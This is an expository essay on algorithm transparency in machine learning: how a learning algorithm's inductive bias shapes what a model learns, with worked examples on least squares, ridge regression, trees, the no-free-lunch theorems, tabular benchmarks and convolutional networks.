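# Algorithm transparency: how a learning algorithm turns data into a model, and what it can learn

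## What it means to explain a learning algorithm

Algorithm transparency means understanding how a learning algorithm produces a model from data and what relationships it can capture. It does not require examining any particular trained model. It is part of interpretability, the study of how people can understand machine-learning systems, though most work in that field concerns models that already exist. Someone who understands the algorithm well can predict some things about a model before training starts.

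A little notation helps. Write the learning algorithm as a function *A* that takes a dataset *S* and returns a trained model *f*:

*f* = *A*(*S*)

The model *f* is also a function. It takes an input, such as a patient's medical record, and returns an output, such as an estimated risk of death. *A* covers everything that turns *S* into *f*: the form of the model, the training objective, the optimiser, the starting values and the settings. Most modern algorithms draw random numbers, so two runs of the same *A* on the same *S* can return different models.

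This notation separates three questions that people often confuse: how *A* works, how *f* works, and why *f* gave one particular output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict death from pneumonia, which assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. To explain why the model gave one particular patient a low risk, we can say that she has asthma. To explain how the model works, we can say that, among other things, it lowers its estimate for every asthmatic. An explanation of the algorithm does not mention asthma. It says that a procedure that minimises prediction error on past records will use any association that reduces the error, including one that the hospital's own treatment created. That explanation also applies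 to another hospital's data, and it is a reason for caution before anyone uses such a model to decide who gets treatment first.

### The parts of the procedure

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the hard case for algorithm transparency. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep-learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture fixes the form of the network, a chain of simple calculations in which each layer works on the numbers from the layer before. The parameters, written together as θ, are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. The task takes the form of a loss *L*(θ), which measures how far the network's outputs fall from the correct outputs in the dataset. The learning rule then changes the parameters so as to lower the loss. Its basic version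 is gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇*L*(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the parameters after t steps. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, so the minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training starts from random parameter values and repeats this step many times. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape over all possible parameter settings (the error surface or loss landscape) and training as a walk downhill.

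Engineers hold back some data to check the model. De Laat's *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) describes a common routine in which they train the model on 80% of the examples and watch its errors on the other 20%, the test set. When the test errors begin to rise while the training errors are still falling, the model has started to overfit, which means it is matching peculiarities of the training examples that new data will not share. The pneumonia model could have scored very well on such a test because, as Lipton points out, engineers usually draw both sets at random from the same source. A good test score therefore shows only that a model handles data similar to its training data.

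There is a further difficulty when a model has many parameters. Take three data points at which the output equals the input: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The straight line *f*(x) = x passes through all of them. So does every curve of the form

*f*(x) = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3, whatever the value of c. At x = 4 the line gives 4, the curve with c = 1 gives 10, and the curve with c = −1 gives −2. A model that can represent all of these curves is overparameterised for this dataset: many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly and disagree everywhere else. Classical learning theory did best with simple models that have few parameters. Neural networks, Simon and colleagues note, are overparameterised and yet generalise better than the classical theory can guarantee or explain.

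### Lipton's test and Molnar's definition

Lipton established the term in the interpretability literature. He sorted transparency into three levels according to what a person understands. *Simulatability* applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the learning algorithm.

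Lipton uses linear models to illustrate algorithmic transparency. We know the shape of their error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on datasets nobody has seen yet, provided that no inputs are redundant. This guarantee matters most when a system retrains itself automatically on new data and no one examines each new model. Deep learning lacked this kind of transparency when Lipton wrote. Its optimisation methods clearly worked, but researchers did not understand how and could not guarantee in advance that the methods would work on a new problem.

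A model can be transparent at one of these levels but not at another. A linear model with a hundred thousand inputs is too large for anyone to simulate, though the theory of its training is complete. A neural network with two hidden units is small enough to work through on paper, but gradient descent from different starting values can still leave it with different weights.

The section *Scope of Interpretability* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning defines algorithm transparency more broadly, as how an algorithm learns a model from data and what kinds of relationships it can learn. This requires knowledge of the algorithm, but not of the data or the learned model. Molnar's example of high transparency is the method of least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising the sum of squared errors and which statisticians have studied thoroughly. His other example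 is the convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across an entire image. One can explain that such a network learns edge detectors in its lowest layers without knowing what any particular network learned or how it classified a given photograph. (The edge detectors may depend on the statistics of natural images as well as on the algorithm.) Molnar rates deep learning in general as less transparent because it is not clear exactly how it works.

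Lipton's test is sharper, but it leaves out much of what one would want to know. A proof that training always ends at the same solution does not show what that solution is like. Uniqueness is also not strictly necessary, because an algorithm with several possible end points could still be well understood if one could say which are likely and what they have in common. Molnar's phrase about the kinds of relationship an algorithm can pick up includes these questions, although he gives no test for it.

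### One term, several meanings

Later authors use the term in other ways, often applying it to *f* instead of *A*. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, apply it to the procedure a model follows to generate its output. Their example is k-nearest neighbours, a method that classifies a new case by finding the most similar stored cases and copying their label. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) defines the term in much the same way, as do Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods. They cite Lipton, but they put k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) under algorithmic transparency and linear regression, Lipton's own example, under decomposability.

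Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the term in both senses. They define it by the process that leads from a model's input to its output, but then call linear models transparent because of the shape of the error surface, which is a fact about training. They also nest the levels, so that every simulatable model counts as algorithmically transparent. That is reasonable if the term describes *f*, but the network with two hidden units is a counterexample if it describes *A*.

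Other definitions focus on training. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines algorithmic transparency as understanding the training process and its dynamics, and counts deep models as less transparent because they have no unique solution. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) includes both the learning algorithm and its "decision-making processes", so its definition also covers the finished model. Some uses of the term differ more. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024) requires that one can in principle retrace a computation from the factors that make up the problem, so on a digital computer, for instance, the result must not depend on how the machine represents a real number. De Laat uses "algorithmic transparency" for a field that tests finished models for discrimination.

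From here on, algorithm transparency means an understanding of *A*, in the sense of Lipton and Molnar. The main reason is that the input-to-output sense adds little to existing terms. Billa and colleagues require that the mathematical process from input to output be fully open to scrutiny. Any neural network whose weights are available meets the literal requirement, since anyone can check every multiplication. A person can follow the procedure of k-nearest neighbours but not that of a large network, and the word for that property is already simulatability. The training sense has no other common name.

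Explaining a learning algorithm also differs from watching a model train. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability (research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks), notes that most of this research treats the trained model as static. A newer line of work follows how mechanisms form, change and disappear during training, using public models such as Pythia, whose developers released intermediate checkpoints. A finding about observed training runs adds to algorithm transparency to the extent that it also holds for runs nobody has observed.

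### Disclosure and understanding

In law and policy, "algorithmic transparency" usually means the release of information. De Laat argues that a call for transparency has to specify what an organisation should disclose (the data, the construction of the model, or its use in decisions) and to whom (oversight bodies, the people affected, or everybody). He concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should see everything, because full publication would endanger privacy, help people game the system and weaken companies' competitive position. He also takes seriously the objection that disclosure may achieve little, because even experts often cannot interpret the model they receive.

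The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that providers must draw up. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, this includes the design specifications of the model and of the training process, the training methods and techniques, and the key design choices, with "the rationale and assumptions made". The fuller extract in Prighter's *Annex XI* also lists what the model is designed to optimise for, its architecture and its number of parameters. According to the European Commission, providers must make technical documentation available to downstream providers and, on request, to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but they need only publish a summary of the training content.

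The words about rationale and assumptions come closest to requiring an understanding of *A*. But a provider can only write down what it knows. Suppose a company records that it chose a certain learning rate because models trained with it scored better in trials. This rationale is truthful, but an inspector can't learn from it why the learning rate helped or what else it changed. Such entries are likely to be common because, as Simon and colleagues write, engineers still train neural networks with methods they found largely by trial and error.

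A learning algorithm can be fully published and still be hard to explain. Simon and colleagues write that in deep learning "nothing about the learning process is hidden": the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and a researcher with access can record every weight, gradient and loss value. They think the obstacle is complexity. The update rule fits on one line, but a training run applies it many times to an enormous number of parameters, and the right change to each depends on the current values of the others. The outcome also depends in subtle ways on the settings, and on data that nobody has managed to describe simply. Running *A* always shows what it returns, but the result is a trained model that must itself be inspected, which is the subject of the other two questions. Simon and colleagues believe that the learning process has regularities despite its complexity,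 and they propose a "learning mechanics" to describe them.

People can also understand a learning algorithm when a company doesn't disclose its data or model. Lipton reports, citing a technical document from the American credit-scoring company FICO, that the company trains its credit models by logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. A statistician knows a great deal about how logistic regression behaves without having seen FICO's data or weights.

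### Inductive bias

In the example with three points, the line and the curves fit the data equally well, so something in the algorithm must determine which one it chooses. Machine-learning researchers call this the inductive bias. The idea goes back at least to Mitchell, whose 1980 definition Gordon and desJardins quote: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice. Without an inductive bias, an algorithm would have no grounds for predicting 4 at x = 4 rather than 10, −2 or any other number.

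The bias can enter in several places. The hypothesis class, which is the set of functions the algorithm can return, may contain only straight lines, in which case the three points leave only one candidate. If the class includes the curves, the objective may penalise large values of c. If neither the class nor the objective singles out one function, the choice depends on the optimiser and its starting point. Researchers call this last part the implicit bias, because nobody wrote it into the objective.

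To understand a learning algorithm is therefore largely to know its inductive bias. With that knowledge one could answer questions such as these before training:

- Which functions can the algorithm return, and which can it never return, whatever the data?
- When many functions fit the training data, which of them will it return?
- Would a second run, with different random numbers or with the examples in another order, end at the same function?
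- Which patterns will the model pick up early, and so possess even if training stops early?
- If engineers train the model further on new data, what will change on inputs that the new data do not cover?
- How will the model behave on inputs unlike any in the training set?

For least squares, a page of linear algebra answers most of them.

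## The assumptions built into simple learning algorithms

In 1980 Mitchell argued that a learner with no inductive bias cannot generalise at all. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) show why with an example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. A person wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no facts: whether it is hot, whether it is brightly coloured and whether it reeks. These allow 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. Suppose the person has tasted five of them. Each of the other three may be tasty or not, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to label them, all consistent with the five known labels.

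Any prediction for the three untasted bowls is right about all three under one completion, two of them under three completions, one under another three, and none under the last. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct answers out of a possible 24. Every prediction gets the same score, so averaged over all the completions, a careful method does no better than a coin toss. More data doesn't help. With twenty yes-or-no inputs there are 1,048,576 possible bowls, and a person who had tasted all but one would still have only a 50% chance of predicting the last one correctly.

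### No free lunch and its critics

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this result for error on inputs outside the training set. Loosely speaking, any two learning algorithms each beat the other on the same number of possible true relationships. The result covers cross-validation, in which engineers compare several candidate methods on held-back data and keep the one with the lowest error. By Wolpert's count, keeping the one with the highest error works just as well. Researchers call such results no-free-lunch theorems.

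Nobody chooses methods by their highest error, so either choosing by lowest error needs a better defence or the count is odd. Critics have mostly objected to the count, which gives every completion of the table the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on an earlier analysis by Rao and colleagues, point out that equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible. The odds on an unseen case stay at fifty-fifty however many cases one has seen, so all algorithms tie. Wolpert had anticipated this objection. He argued that unequal weights could favour a rival algorithm just as easily as one's own, so anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has the burden of proof, because his claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on equal weights and he never justified them.

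Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the assumption against real data. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. The chance that a random string has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself is at most about one in a million. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of real data and used the networks' predictions to encode the labels in fewer bits, counting the compressed network as part of the code. For most of the datasets, the total was well below what random labels would need, so real labels are very unlikely to be the kind of random draw that the theorem averages over.

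Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting of problems as a tool for proving theorems, not a belief he recommends, and accepts that the real world may be far from uniform. But he adds that unequal weights alone are not enough to choose an algorithm. Expected performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the problems that actually occur. Formally, it is an inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the algorithm and the other giving the probability of each problem. In his view, even cross-validation rests on an assumption about this match that no one has formalised.

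That last point seems right, so explaining why an algorithm works requires describing both the algorithm and a regularity in the data that it exploits.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker theorem that does not require all situations to be weighted equally. Under this theorem, every algorithm that takes only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. But they note that many standard algorithms also take a hypothesis class *H*, which the user picks for the problem, so that *f* = *A*(*S*, *H*). Learning theory can offer guarantees relative to *H*. For suitable classes and enough data, a method that minimises training error will come close to the best function in *H*, whatever the true relationship is, while a method that maximises training error will not. The theorem therefore gives no reason to treat the two methods as equally justified. Someone who knows the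 subject must still choose *H*.

### Restriction bias and preference bias

An algorithm can favour some functions over others in two ways. One is a restriction bias, a limit on the functions it can express. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a page of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a learner that predicts which articles a user will read. It can use only conjunctions, rules that join conditions with "and". After seeing 5 of the 16 possible combinations of inputs, it can make predictions about combinations it hasn't seen, because few conjunctions fit all five. But if the user's taste doesn't follow such a rule, the learner ends up with no hypothesis. A single mislabelled article can have the same effect.

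A preference bias keeps all the functions available but ranks them. The textbook's example is the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Trees can represent any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs, and the usual algorithms favour small trees over large ones. *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* traces the distinction between the two kinds of bias to Rendell, who in 1986 called them exclusive and preferential. Many algorithms have both kinds of bias. Lecture notes on decision trees by Riddle (1999) give the example of a linear learner, which can return only linear functions and whose tuning procedure adds a preference among them.

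The difference shows when the assumption behind the bias is wrong. No amount of data will get a curve out of a class of straight lines, whereas enough data can usually overcome a preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He fits polynomials, sums of terms *w*ⱼ*x*ʲ, by minimising

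error on the data + Σⱼ γʲ*w*ⱼ², with γ > 1

so that each higher power of *x* costs more to use. When the data lie on a straight line, this model settles on the line even though it could return a very wiggly curve. Wilson compared it with a plain second-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one on three problems, with varying amounts of data. The penalised 15th-order polynomial did as well as the others or better at every size. These were toy problems with one input and a penalty that suited them, so they establish that a preference can do the work of a restriction, which is less than Wilson's general claim.

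### Four algorithms and three points

Four standard algorithms trained on the earlier points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) give very different outputs at *x* = 10.

For straight lines *f*(*x*) = *b* + *wx*, the sum of squared errors that least squares minimises forms a smooth bowl over the possible values of *b* and *w*, and at the bottom of the bowl its slope is zero in both directions. Write *X* for the table of inputs, with a column of ones added for *b*, *y* for the list of outputs and β for the pair (*b*, *w*). Setting the slopes to zero gives the normal equations:

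*X*ᵀ*X*β = *X*ᵀ*y*

For the three points, the equations are 3*b* + 6*w* = 6 and 6*b* + 14*w* = 14. The solution is *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, so the prediction at *x* = 10 is 10. The order of the examples does not affect the line, and a second run returns the same one.

The same algebra shows how sensitive the prediction is before anyone has measured an output. With inputs at 1, 2 and 3, the prediction at *x* = 10 is always

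−(11/3)*y*₁ + (1/3)*y*₂ + (13/3)*y*₃

A one-unit error in the third measurement therefore moves the prediction by more than four units. If *y*₃ had been 4, the algorithm would have returned 14.33.

The normal equations have exactly one solution when no column of *X* is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the table contains the same input twice, under two names. Weights of 1 and 0 fit the three points perfectly, and so do ½ and ½, or 5 and −4. These solutions give the same predictions as long as the two columns match, but different ones if somebody later mistypes a value in one column. The same problem arises in any overparameterised model.

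Ridge regression removes the ambiguity by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, with λ > 0. Its equations always have a single solution, and if a column appears twice, it divides the weight equally. To see what else the penalty does, break the table of inputs down into perpendicular directions, each with a number *s* (its singular value) that measures how strongly the data vary along it. Ridge takes the least-squares weight along each direction and multiplies it by

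*s*² / (*s*² + λ)

With λ = 1, a direction with *s* = 10 keeps 100/101 of its weight, about 99%, while a direction with *s* = 0.5 keeps 0.25/1.25, or 20%. The algorithm therefore shrinks weights only slightly along directions in which the training cases differ a lot, and much more along directions in which they hardly differ.

On the three points, ridge regression no longer fits the data exactly. Engineers usually leave *b* out of the penalty, which is the same as measuring the input from its average. The inputs are then −1, 0 and 1, *s*² is 2, and with λ = 1 the slope shrinks from 1 to 2/3. The prediction at *x* = 10 is 2 + 8 × 2/3 = 7.33. Recording the same inputs in tenths, as 10, 20 and 30, raises *s*² to 200 and the prediction for the same case to 9.96. The new units add no information, and least squares would give 10 either way. The choice of units is therefore part of the inductive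 bias of ridge regression.

The nearest-neighbour method only stores the data, so it does not train in the usual sense. For numerical outputs, it predicts the average output of the *k* closest stored cases. With *k* = 1, the closest case to *x* = 10 is the one at *x* = 3, so the prediction is 3, and it would be the same at *x* = 1,000,000. With *k* = 3, the prediction is 2 for every *x*. The method assumes that cases close together have similar outputs, and the user chooses how to measure distance. If a hospital compares patients by age in years and weight in grams, a difference of one kilogram counts as much as a difference of a thousand years.

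A decision tree for numerical outputs starts with all the data in one group. The greedy algorithm tries every question of the form "is *x* below *t*?", picks the one that most reduces the squared error around the group averages, and repeats the search within each new group. It never revises an earlier question. For the three points, the squared error around the overall average is 2. Splitting at either 1.5 or 2.5 reduces it to 0.5, so the algorithm needs a rule for ties. A fully grown tree ends with each point in its own group whichever split comes first, and it predicts 3 at *x* = 10. But if the engineer stops after one question, the prediction at *x* = 10 depends on the tie-break. It is 2.5 with the split at 1.5 and 3 with the split at 2.5.

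The order in which an algorithm searches possible models also leads it to favour some over others. *Decision Tree Learning*, a Montana State University course summary, says that ID3, a classic tree algorithm, roughly favours short trees and trees with the most informative questions near the top. Riddle's notes attribute ID3's bias entirely to its search order, because its hypothesis class excludes nothing.

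| Algorithm | Prediction at *x* = 2.4 | Prediction at *x* = 10 | Fits the three points exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.4 | 10 | Yes |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 2.27 | 7.33 | No |
| One nearest neighbour | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Fully grown tree | 2 | 3 | Yes |

At *x* = 2.4 the predictions are within half a unit of one another, and a test set drawn from between 1 and 3 would give little indication of how far apart they are at *x* = 10. The data also don't determine which prediction is best. The prediction of 10 is probably correct if *x* is a number of tickets and *y* is their total price, but the prediction of 3 may be much closer if *x* is the dose of a drug whose effect levels off.

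### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function has two yes-or-no inputs, written as 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear function *f* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ can express it. For any such function,

*f*(0, 0) + *f*(1, 1) = *f*(0, 1) + *f*(1, 0)

because both sides equal 2*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂. Exclusive-or needs 0 on the left and 2 on the right. Treating every value above one half as a 1 does not help, since the left side would have to be at most 1 and the right side more than 1. Given all four rows, least squares returns 0.5 for each of them. The restriction is easy to lift, though. If the engineer adds the product *x*₁*x*₂ as a third input, the function *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ is exactly right, and least squares will find it.

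A decision tree can express exclusive-or with two levels of splits, but the greedy algorithm has trouble finding them. Half of the four rows have the output 1, and splitting on either *x*₁ or *x*₂ leaves that proportion unchanged in each group. Neither split reduces the error, so an algorithm that stops when no split helps will stop immediately. If it continues, the second level solves the problem. An irrelevant third input makes the right splits harder to find, because it may by chance show a slight association with the output and be chosen for the first split. With ten inputs and an output of 1 whenever an odd number of them are 1, no split reduces the error until the tree has already split on nine inputs.

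The search causes this failure, since the hypothesis class contains the right tree. An algorithm that compares whole trees would find it. Billa and colleagues benchmarked several methods, including one of this type that looks for a provably optimal tree. They describe its trees as smaller than greedy ones and competitive in accuracy, but they found that methods that optimise for small size in this way take much longer to train.

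Least squares, nearest neighbours and a greedy tree all fail to predict a missing row of exclusive-or. If the training data are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), with outputs 0, 1 and 1, the correct output for (1, 1) is 0. Least squares fits the three rows exactly with *x*₁ + *x*₂ and returns 2. The two nearest neighbours of (1, 1) both have the output 1, so the nearest-neighbour method returns 1, and so does a greedy tree. All three methods assume in some way that the inputs act separately or that similar cases have similar outputs, but in exclusive-or, changing either input alone always reverses the output. An algorithm built to assume such reversals would get this row right but do badly on most ordinary data.

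### The evidence from tables of data

Companies and hospitals hold much of their data in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each measurement. For a long time, the strongest methods for such data were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add many small trees one at a time, training each new tree to correct the remaining errors. The title of a 2022 paper by Grinsztajn and colleagues, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, gives a fair idea of where the debate stood.

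One possible explanation is that a tree splits on one column at a time, and a column such as age or blood pressure usually means something by itself. Rotating the data makes each new column a mixture of the old ones but keeps the distances between cases the same, so the nearest-neighbour method makes the same predictions as before. So do least squares and ridge regression. But a tree that could once split patients at age 65 now has to approximate that split with many smaller ones, each on a single new column. The tree's bias helps only as long as the original columns are the right ones to split on.

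An algorithm can still learn when its bias fits the data poorly. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables, including data on advertising clicks and airline delays, into images in which each pixel stood for one column. They then trained small convolutional networks on the images. Such networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which makes no sense when the pixels stand for unrelated columns. The networks still predicted well. The researchers also calculated an upper limit on each network's error from its training error and compressed size, and this limit was close to the actual test error. They conclude that a general preference for simple functions accounts for nearly all of the success. However, the experiment did not compare the networks with trees, so it does not show how much the wrong assumption about neighbours reduced their accuracy.

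Later benchmarks have changed the ranking. *TabArena* (2025), which introduced a continuously updated benchmark, found that boosted trees were still strong but that deep learning had caught up when it was given more time and several models were combined. On smaller datasets, the best results came from tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on a very large number of datasets. Given a new table, such a network reads all the labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without changing its parameters. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists 51 TabArena datasets and reports that every method receives identical splits of the data, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

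By 2026 the foundation models had moved further ahead. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that they now frequently beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized benchmarks. *TabICLv2* (2026) claims the state of the art on TabArena for its own model, and *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), by a different group, also puts that model at the top, together with TabPFN v2.5. The same paper notes that CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, performs very well with no tuning.

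Boosted trees still do better on some datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, with the boosted-tree method XGBoost on eight medical datasets. XGBoost scored 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.792 on eICU, two collections of intensive-care records, while TabICL scored 0.800 and 0.771. Both gaps are well outside the reported margins. TabICL scored higher on the diabetes and heart datasets, but by less than the reported margins.

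The success of these models makes the learning algorithm harder to explain. Their inductive bias comes largely from their training datasets. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), these datasets are often entirely synthetic, generated from random systems of cause and effect. The developers of one model, Mitra, mixed in data from ensembles of trees so that the network would also learn the kind of boundary that trees draw. An engineer can thus choose a bias by choosing what to simulate. But the procedure that turns a new table into predictions is now itself a trained network. Anyone can derive the least-squares prediction at *x* = 10 on paper, but the practical way to find TabICLv2's prediction is to run it.

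Even when algorithms are simple, knowing their biases may not be enough to pick the best one for a given dataset. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which algorithm would perform best from measurable properties of each dataset, such as its size and how close its relationships are to linear. This worked for numerical outputs (nine algorithms, 137 datasets), but not reliably for yes-or-no outputs (seven algorithms, 79 datasets). They attribute the unreliable results to the available measures of a dataset's complexity. If they are right, better predictions depend more on learning about the data than on learning about the algorithms.

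### The random forest

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, often several hundred. The algorithm trains each tree on a random sample of the data. It draws as many rows as the dataset has, putting each row back after drawing it, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. At each split, it usually considers only a random selection of the columns, which makes the trees less alike.

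For the three points, we can calculate the forest's prediction at *x* = 10 without growing any trees. A fully grown tree returns the output for the largest *x* in its resample. Three draws from three points have 27 equally likely results. The largest value is 3 in 19 of them, 2 in seven and 1 in one. The average is (19 × 3 + 7 × 2 + 1) / 27, or about 2.67, and the forest's prediction approaches this number as trees are added. Two forests grown from different random numbers contain different trees, so the algorithm strictly fails Lipton's test of a unique solution. But their predictions converge as the number of trees grows, which is the more useful guarantee.

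Suppose a hospital trains a forest of 500 trees on its pneumonia records, and each tree ends in 1,000 groups. Each tree then contains 999 questions, so the forest contains 499,500. Each question is easy to read ("is the patient over 65?"), but nobody can hold half a million of them in mind. A single prediction uses only the questions on one path through each tree, perhaps a dozen per tree, or about 6,000 in total. For this reason, Lipton suggests that simulatability may come in two versions, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the work behind a single prediction. He also remarks that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

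A statistician who knows the algorithm can tell the hospital some useful things about this forest without inspecting it. For example, if a patient is older than anyone in the records, the forest will give her the same estimate as if she were the highest age on record. But the statistician can't say whether the forest lowers its estimate for patients with asthma, or for which of them. To find out, someone has to run the same patients' records through it twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the estimates.

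## What an architecture can represent and what it learns easily

A greedy tree learner can fail to learn exclusive-or even though its hypothesis class contains the right tree. Neural networks have a similar gap between what they can represent and what training finds. Simon and colleagues write that the earliest theoretical questions in machine learning were which functions a model can represent (its expressivity) and how to learn those functions from data. The best-known expressivity results for neural networks are the universal approximation theorems, which Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published in 1989.

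### Universal approximation

The theorems concern a network with one hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, a network with a large enough hidden layer has some setting of the weights that keeps its output within that margin of the function over the whole range.

The case of a single input shows why. A hidden unit can act as a switch that turns on when *x* passes a threshold. One switch can raise the output at 0.30 and another can lower it again at 0.32, which makes a block 0.02 wide. If a function on the range from 0 to 1 has a slope that is never steeper than 1, fifty such blocks side by side, each as high as the function at the block's midpoint, stay within 0.01 of the function.

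Setting the weights this way requires already knowing the function. A training algorithm has only examples, and the theorems do not show that it will find good weights or what the network will do between those examples. The network may also have to be very large. With ten inputs instead of one, the same grid has 50¹⁰ blocks, about 10¹⁷.

Polynomials of unlimited order and decision trees of unlimited size can also approximate any continuous function, so universality doesn't distinguish neural networks from them. A universal class contains close approximations to the line through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and to every other continuous curve through those points, so knowing that a class is universal doesn't help predict the output at *x* = 4.

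### Convolution

Convolutional networks show how an architecture can favour some functions over others. If a fully connected layer turns a 32 × 32 greyscale image into another grid of the same size, each of the 1,024 outputs depends on all 1,024 pixels, which takes 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer adds two restrictions, locality and weight sharing. Locality means each output depends only on a small window of pixels, say 3 × 3, which reduces the number of weights to 9,216. Weight sharing means every window uses the same nine weights, called a filter, so the layer has only nine weights in total. Real layers have many filters, but 64 of them would need only 576 weights here. These counts leave out additive constants and assume padding at the borders.

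Weight sharing has a useful consequence. For a single row of pixels *x*, a filter with weights *w* computes

*y*(*i*) = Σₖ *w*(*k*) *x*(*i* + *k*)

If the picture moves *s* pixels to the right, *x*(*i*) becomes *x*(*i* − *s*), and the formula gives *y*(*i* − *s*), which is the old output moved by the same *s* pixels. This property is called translation equivariance. A filter that responds to a cat's ear on the left of a photograph will respond to the same ear on the right without another training example. A fully connected layer could learn to do this too, but it would need examples of ears in both places. In real networks the property is only approximate, because of the borders and because some layers skip positions.

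### Edge detectors

Molnar used the edge detector as an example of what a convolutional network learns. A filter with the weights −1 and 1 subtracts each pixel from its neighbour on the right. Applied to the row 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, it returns 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, where the 5 marks the edge. The same layer can equally well represent a filter that blurs the image, or one with arbitrary weights, so locality and weight sharing alone do not explain why training so often produces edge detectors.

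Much of the reason convolutional networks learn edge detectors lies in the photographs they are trained on. Neighbouring pixels in a natural image are usually similar, except where one object ends and another begins. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, used a method with no convolution and no labels to search for a set of patterns that could reproduce any small patch of a natural image as a sum of only a few of them. The resulting patterns were small, oriented bands of light and dark, much like the edge detectors of a convolutional network.

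So convolution is not necessary for learning edge detectors. It is probably not sufficient either, since images made of independent random pixels contain no edges worth detecting. Molnar's claim holds up better if it is limited to convolutional networks trained to recognise objects in natural photographs. We can still predict before training that such a network will learn edge detectors, using only a general fact about photographs and without examining the particular dataset.

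### Texture and shape

Data can also explain behaviour that at first seems to come from the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs.

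To test the role of the training data, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The same architecture, trained on these images, classified by shape about 81% of the time. Locality alone therefore doesn't explain a reliance on texture, even though a small window can take in a patch of fur but not the outline of a whole cat.

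*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) traced much of the original bias to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Engineers commonly crop images at random, which often removes the object's outline and leaves its texture. Networks trained with milder cropping and added blur, noise and colour distortion classified images by shape most of the time. Changing the architecture had much smaller effects. Engineers choose the augmentation, so it is part of the learning algorithm *A*, but it is separate from convolution. Predicting texture bias from locality would therefore have given the correct result for the standard network, though largely for the wrong reason, and an incorrect result for the retrained networks.

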